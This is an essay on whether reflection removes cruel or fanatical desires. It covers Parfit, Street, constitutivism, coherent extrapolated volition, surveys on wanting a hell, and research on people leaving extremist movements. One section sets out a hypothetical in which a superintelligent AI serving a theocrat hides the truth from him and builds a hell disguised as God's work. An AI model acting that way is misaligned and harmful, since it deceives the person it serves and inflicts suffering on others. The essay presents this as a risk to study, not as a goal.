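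Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Street accepts that such a Caligula would therefore have good reason to torture people. She thinks this sounds outrageous mainly because nobody has imagined Caligula in enough detail. On her view, a being whose only aim was to torture people would be so unlike any human that we should think of him as an alien, and the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him.

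Derek Parfit held that an aim can be irrational even if it involves no mistake of fact or logic. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described a man who cares about his future pain as much as anyone does, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad as on any other day. If his preference is irrational in itself, as most people think, Caligula's preference may be irrational too.

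Street's reply depends on how we fill in the story. On one reading, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins, and he bitterly regrets the agony he has arranged. His earlier and later selves then conflict as two people with opposing interests might. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that such a deep change of preferences complicates the case, and argues for a reading that Street leaves out.

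In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that what agony feels like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, whatever else they want. On this view, the agony of Caligula's victims also gives him a reason to stop, and he fails to respond to it. Parfit also argued that nobody could deserve to suffer, because nobody is responsible for their actions in the way that desert would require. If he was right, retributive desire rests on a false belief. A sadist need not hold that belief, since he doesn't care whether his victims deserve their pain.

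Other philosophers look for a flaw that Caligula would have to admit. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects his earlier account of how we can use reason to criticise desires and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. This brings him close to constitutivism, the view that some moral requirements follow simply from being an agent. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) leaves aside whether the view is true and examines what it would require. One version would forbid people to interfere with others' use of their reason, which torture plainly does.

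David Enoch raised the best-known objection to constitutivism in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). If being an agent requires respect for others, Caligula can say he is content to be a "shmagent" instead, who makes plans and carries them out like an agent but lacks that respect. Constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency, since only an agent can even ask for a reason to be one. But if Caligula can't help being an agent, it's unclear how agency could require a respect that he lacks.

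Even a sound proof that Caligula is wrong might not change him. Parfit hoped that people who knew the facts and reasoned without distortion would come to share similar moral beliefs, but Forethought doubts that they would act on them. If moral beliefs are inherently motivating, people who like their present aims have a reason to avoid learning the moral truth, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs aren't inherently motivating, people could learn the truth and carry on as before, like the many people who believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

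Unlike the hypothetical Caligula, actual cruel people usually want other things besides cruelty, such as friends, respect or a clear conscience, and reflection could bring those wants into conflict with the cruelty. But reflection might not resolve the conflict in the victims' favour. For example, a torturer who loves his daughter could make his aims consistent by sparing her and continuing to torture others.

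### Idealising a fanatic

Some writers on AI hope that machines could do people's reflecting for them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". If Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful AI would give him box B. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people's deepest aims. The AI would work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were".

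"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's idealised wishes largely agreed. A fanatic's wish to torture unbelievers would meet strong opposition, especially from the unbelievers, so the AI would not act on it. That protection disappears if the AI idealises only the wishes of a single ruler or movement.

Althaus and his co-authors regard Yudkowsky's proposal as largely outdated, but they use it to show what could go wrong with any idealised reflection. While a humane person may wish to be more patient or better informed, a fanatic may wish to be more devout, more zealous and less troubled by doubt, and becoming more like the person he wishes to be would then make him worse. A man who believes that he has God's word may also see no room for improvement and regard any change of mind as heresy. Althaus and his co-authors think that such people care more about being proved right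 than about the truth, and that they will change the world to fit their beliefs if they can. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

In their main example, the leader of a theocratic state gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism abroad. He has also allowed guards to rape women prisoners before their execution, to make sure the women were damned. The AI tries to serve his idealised wishes, the ones he would have if he knew more. But to know more, he would have to learn that his most cherished beliefs are false, that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. Nothing he has done suggests he wants to hear this, and it would take away everything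 that gave his life meaning. An AI with his interests at heart might spare him the truth and make the world match his creed.

Althaus and his co-authors speculate that if the creed includes a hell, the AI could create both a paradise and a hell and make them look like God's work. They add that Christianity and Islam leave it to God to judge who belongs in hell, so most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. The danger would come from a ruler who misread his own religion, perhaps because he wanted an excuse for cruelty.

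The result depends heavily on how the AI idealises the ruler, because the same steps in a different order could lead him to opposite convictions. The AI could teach him the facts first and then ask what kind of person he wishes to be. Or it could first make him as devout as he wishes to be and then offer him facts that he would refuse to consider.

The effect of correcting a fanatic's religious beliefs also depends on why he wants sinners to suffer. If he wants it only because he thinks God commands it, the wish should end once he learns that there is no such command. If he wants it because he thinks they deserve it, learning that no God will punish them gives him a reason to do it himself, which would make him more dangerous.

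Yudkowsky had considered a similar case, in which a terrorist group builds an AI of this kind. He suggested that people savvy enough to succeed might also be humble enough to see that they shouldn't just give it a list of commandments. They would instead ask it to work from their deeper moral principles and to include the rest of the world. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a group could steal the technology without acquiring any humility. They do suggest persuading some fanatics to accept a fair procedure by telling them that more knowledge can only confirm their beliefs if those beliefs are true. Someone truly certain would find that hard to refuse, unless he thought it a sin even to test his faith.

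### Reflection with fixed starting points

Many people who are willing to reflect would still put some beliefs off limits. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. With a superintelligent adviser, someone could explore the consequences of a religion, of environmentalism or of an overriding loyalty to one group for the equivalent of millions of years without ever questioning that belief or loyalty.

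Reasoning within a creed can make it harsher or milder. Thomas Aquinas, one of the most careful Christian thinkers, concluded that the saints in heaven would see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, so that they would enjoy their own happiness more. Other Christians, reading the same Bible, have concluded that God will eventually save everyone, or that he will destroy the damned instead of tormenting them. A fixed starting point therefore doesn't guarantee a cruel conclusion, but it does rule out some ways of avoiding one, such as deciding that the text is mistaken.

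Surveys suggest that many people treat some beliefs as closed to revision. Althaus and his co-authors cite a study by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in which about a fifth of participants in Western countries leaned against the idea that people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. In the World Values Survey, about 30% of Americans, more than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Few of these people are fanatics, and it is easy to agree with such a statement when doing so has no consequences. But they might not choose to have an AI question the foundations of their faith.

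People may also refuse to act on what they would want after ideal reflection. In an example from Forethought, a man buying his partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of ethical thought he would no longer see why his partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's. He will probably buy the present anyway. Few people would blame him, but a fanatic can likewise dismiss what he would want after such reflection.

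A wiser self also can't always explain its reasons to the present one, because an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may mean nothing to them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

Even reflection without fixed points may not lead people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but can be very far apart after 100 miles. Likewise, today's moral views may look similar only because nobody has reflected for very long. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would come to agree, but a weaker reason to expect cruelty, because most of the views people might reach have nothing to do with making others suffer.

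### Who would create a hell?

The survey on eternal punishment by Althaus et al. suggests that some people do have extreme retributive desires. Between 11% and 25% of respondents, depending on the country, consistently favoured creating a hell.

Those figures cover only the 1,084 people, out of 3,082, who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and gave a valid age. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave percentages of humanity deserving extremely happy lives and deserving endless pain that added up to more than 110%.

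Of those who remained, 18% to 20% in the United States and Britain and 51% to 57% in the other four countries agreed that people should create a hell. Many who agreed did not count as consistent, because in other answers they chose a shorter punishment or said that less than 1% of humanity deserved an endless one.

The differences between countries are unreliable. After the exclusions, each country had about 180 people on average, so a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Pakistan probably had far fewer people, because only 13% of its participants met the criteria. If a sixth of the original sample was Pakistani, about 67 people remained there, and seven of them consistently favoured a hell. One company recruited the British participants and most of the Americans, and another recruited everyone else. The two companies' American panels differed greatly in religion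 (39% of one were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the other), so some of the differences between countries may be due to the choice of panel.

Wanting a hell was only weakly correlated with sadism (0.25, or about 6% of the variation). It was somewhat more strongly correlated (0.37) with the view that society should always follow the respondent's own core principles, whether or not others agree. This suggests that dogmatism matters at least as much as pleasure in cruelty, though neither explains most of the answers.

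Religion doesn't explain them either. Most people in China and Britain are atheists or agnostics, and China had one of the higher figures. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky shows how such a wish can arise without religious belief. He opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell, yet he insists he would never want to act on it. Reflection may have changed what he endorses without removing the desire.

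The survey can't show what its respondents would want after careful thought, because they weren't asked to think carefully. Paid participants in a hurry may have taken the statement about hell as a question about whether they were against evil people. A more informative study would give them several weeks, the best arguments on each side and some harder questions, such as whether they would still want the wicked to suffer if they learned that their scripture was mistaken, or if the suffering deterred nobody. Those who changed their minds had probably never reflected on the matter before. Those who refused to consider that their scripture might be mistaken would be reflecting only within limits. People who understood every argument and still wanted the wicked to suffer in both cases would be the closest thing to Hare's fanatic that a survey could find.

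Research on the death penalty has come nearest to such a test. In 1972 the American judge Thurgood Marshall predicted that people who learned the facts about executions would turn against them, unless they supported them as retribution. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 by having people read essays about the death penalty. The information reduced support, but much less among people with strong retributive beliefs. Robert Bohm and colleagues later followed students whose views had softened during a course on the subject, and found that most of the change disappeared within a few years. Reading an essay or taking a course involves very little reflection, but these results suggest that reflection weakens retributive desire less than it weakens other reasons for punishing.

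Careful reflection might also come too late. Althaus and his co-authors hope their respondents would never act on such answers, but point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could let people act as quickly as they answer. Someone who would give up the idea of a hell after a month's thought could ask the AI to create one before doing that thinking.

### Why believers leave

The best argument for hope is that most cruel creeds include claims about the world. Nazis believed in a racial theory, communists in laws of history, and religious fanatics in what God has said and will do. Such claims can turn out to be false, and someone who hates people only because of those claims would then have no reason to hate them.

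Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) used newly opened archives to re-examine a small American group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. It found that the group had sought converts before the date, and that after neither event came, its leader recanted and the group soon broke up. This is nearly the opposite of what *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the famous study by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, had reported. In that account the group began seeking converts after the prophecy failed, which seemed to show that failed claims make believers more fervent. However, a creed that promises something on a particular day is unusually easy to test, unlike a claim about punishment after death, which no living believer can check.

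People do leave even violent movements, but researchers distinguish disengagement, which means no longer taking part, from deradicalisation, which means giving up the beliefs. In *Why They Leave*, Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people involved in terrorism. The writers more often cited bad experiences in the group, such as disappointment with its strategy, quarrels with leaders or exhaustion, than outside attractions such as a family or a job. Loss of faith in the ideology was not the main reason they left. Many who leave may therefore still believe that their enemies deserve to suffer.

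People who give up hateful beliefs do not always lose the hateful feelings. For *Addicted to Hate* (2017), Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States. Many had rejected and were ashamed of their old views but still had unwanted hateful thoughts and reactions. They compared the experience to an addiction. As with Sapolsky's fantasy about Hitler, reflection had changed what these people endorsed more than what they felt. This change still protects potential victims, since people who are ashamed of an impulse usually try not to act on it.

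Argument sometimes changes a believer's mind. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for picketing funerals with signs that said God hates gay people. In *Unfollow* (2019), she describes her online conversations with David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger. The church wanted the death penalty for gay people. Abitbol pointed out that Jesus had said only someone without sin should throw the first stone, and that an executed sinner cannot repent. Phelps-Roper still accepted the Bible, and she could find no answer in it. Other doubts followed, and she left the church in 2012.

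Her reflection was limited at first, and a contradiction within the creed helped her get past those limits. An AI that knew a scripture thoroughly could find such contradictions for any believer willing to talk, much as AI models have already argued people out of some conspiracy theories. But Abitbol had also been friendly to her for a long time, and she had begun to care what he thought. Her case may also be unusual, because former members who write books are more reflective than most, and those who considered the same arguments and stayed rarely explain why.

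Whole movements have also become milder, often under outside pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had made polygamy a defining part of its religion. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing a war. In each case people's beliefs changed, but reflection didn't start the change.

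Powerful AI could weaken several of these causes of change. A movement that controlled it might make fewer blunders, spare its members the exhausting work and have little to fear from foreign governments, so fewer members would become disappointed enough to leave. Those who stayed could still learn from a friendly critic, but only if their leaders let them talk to one.
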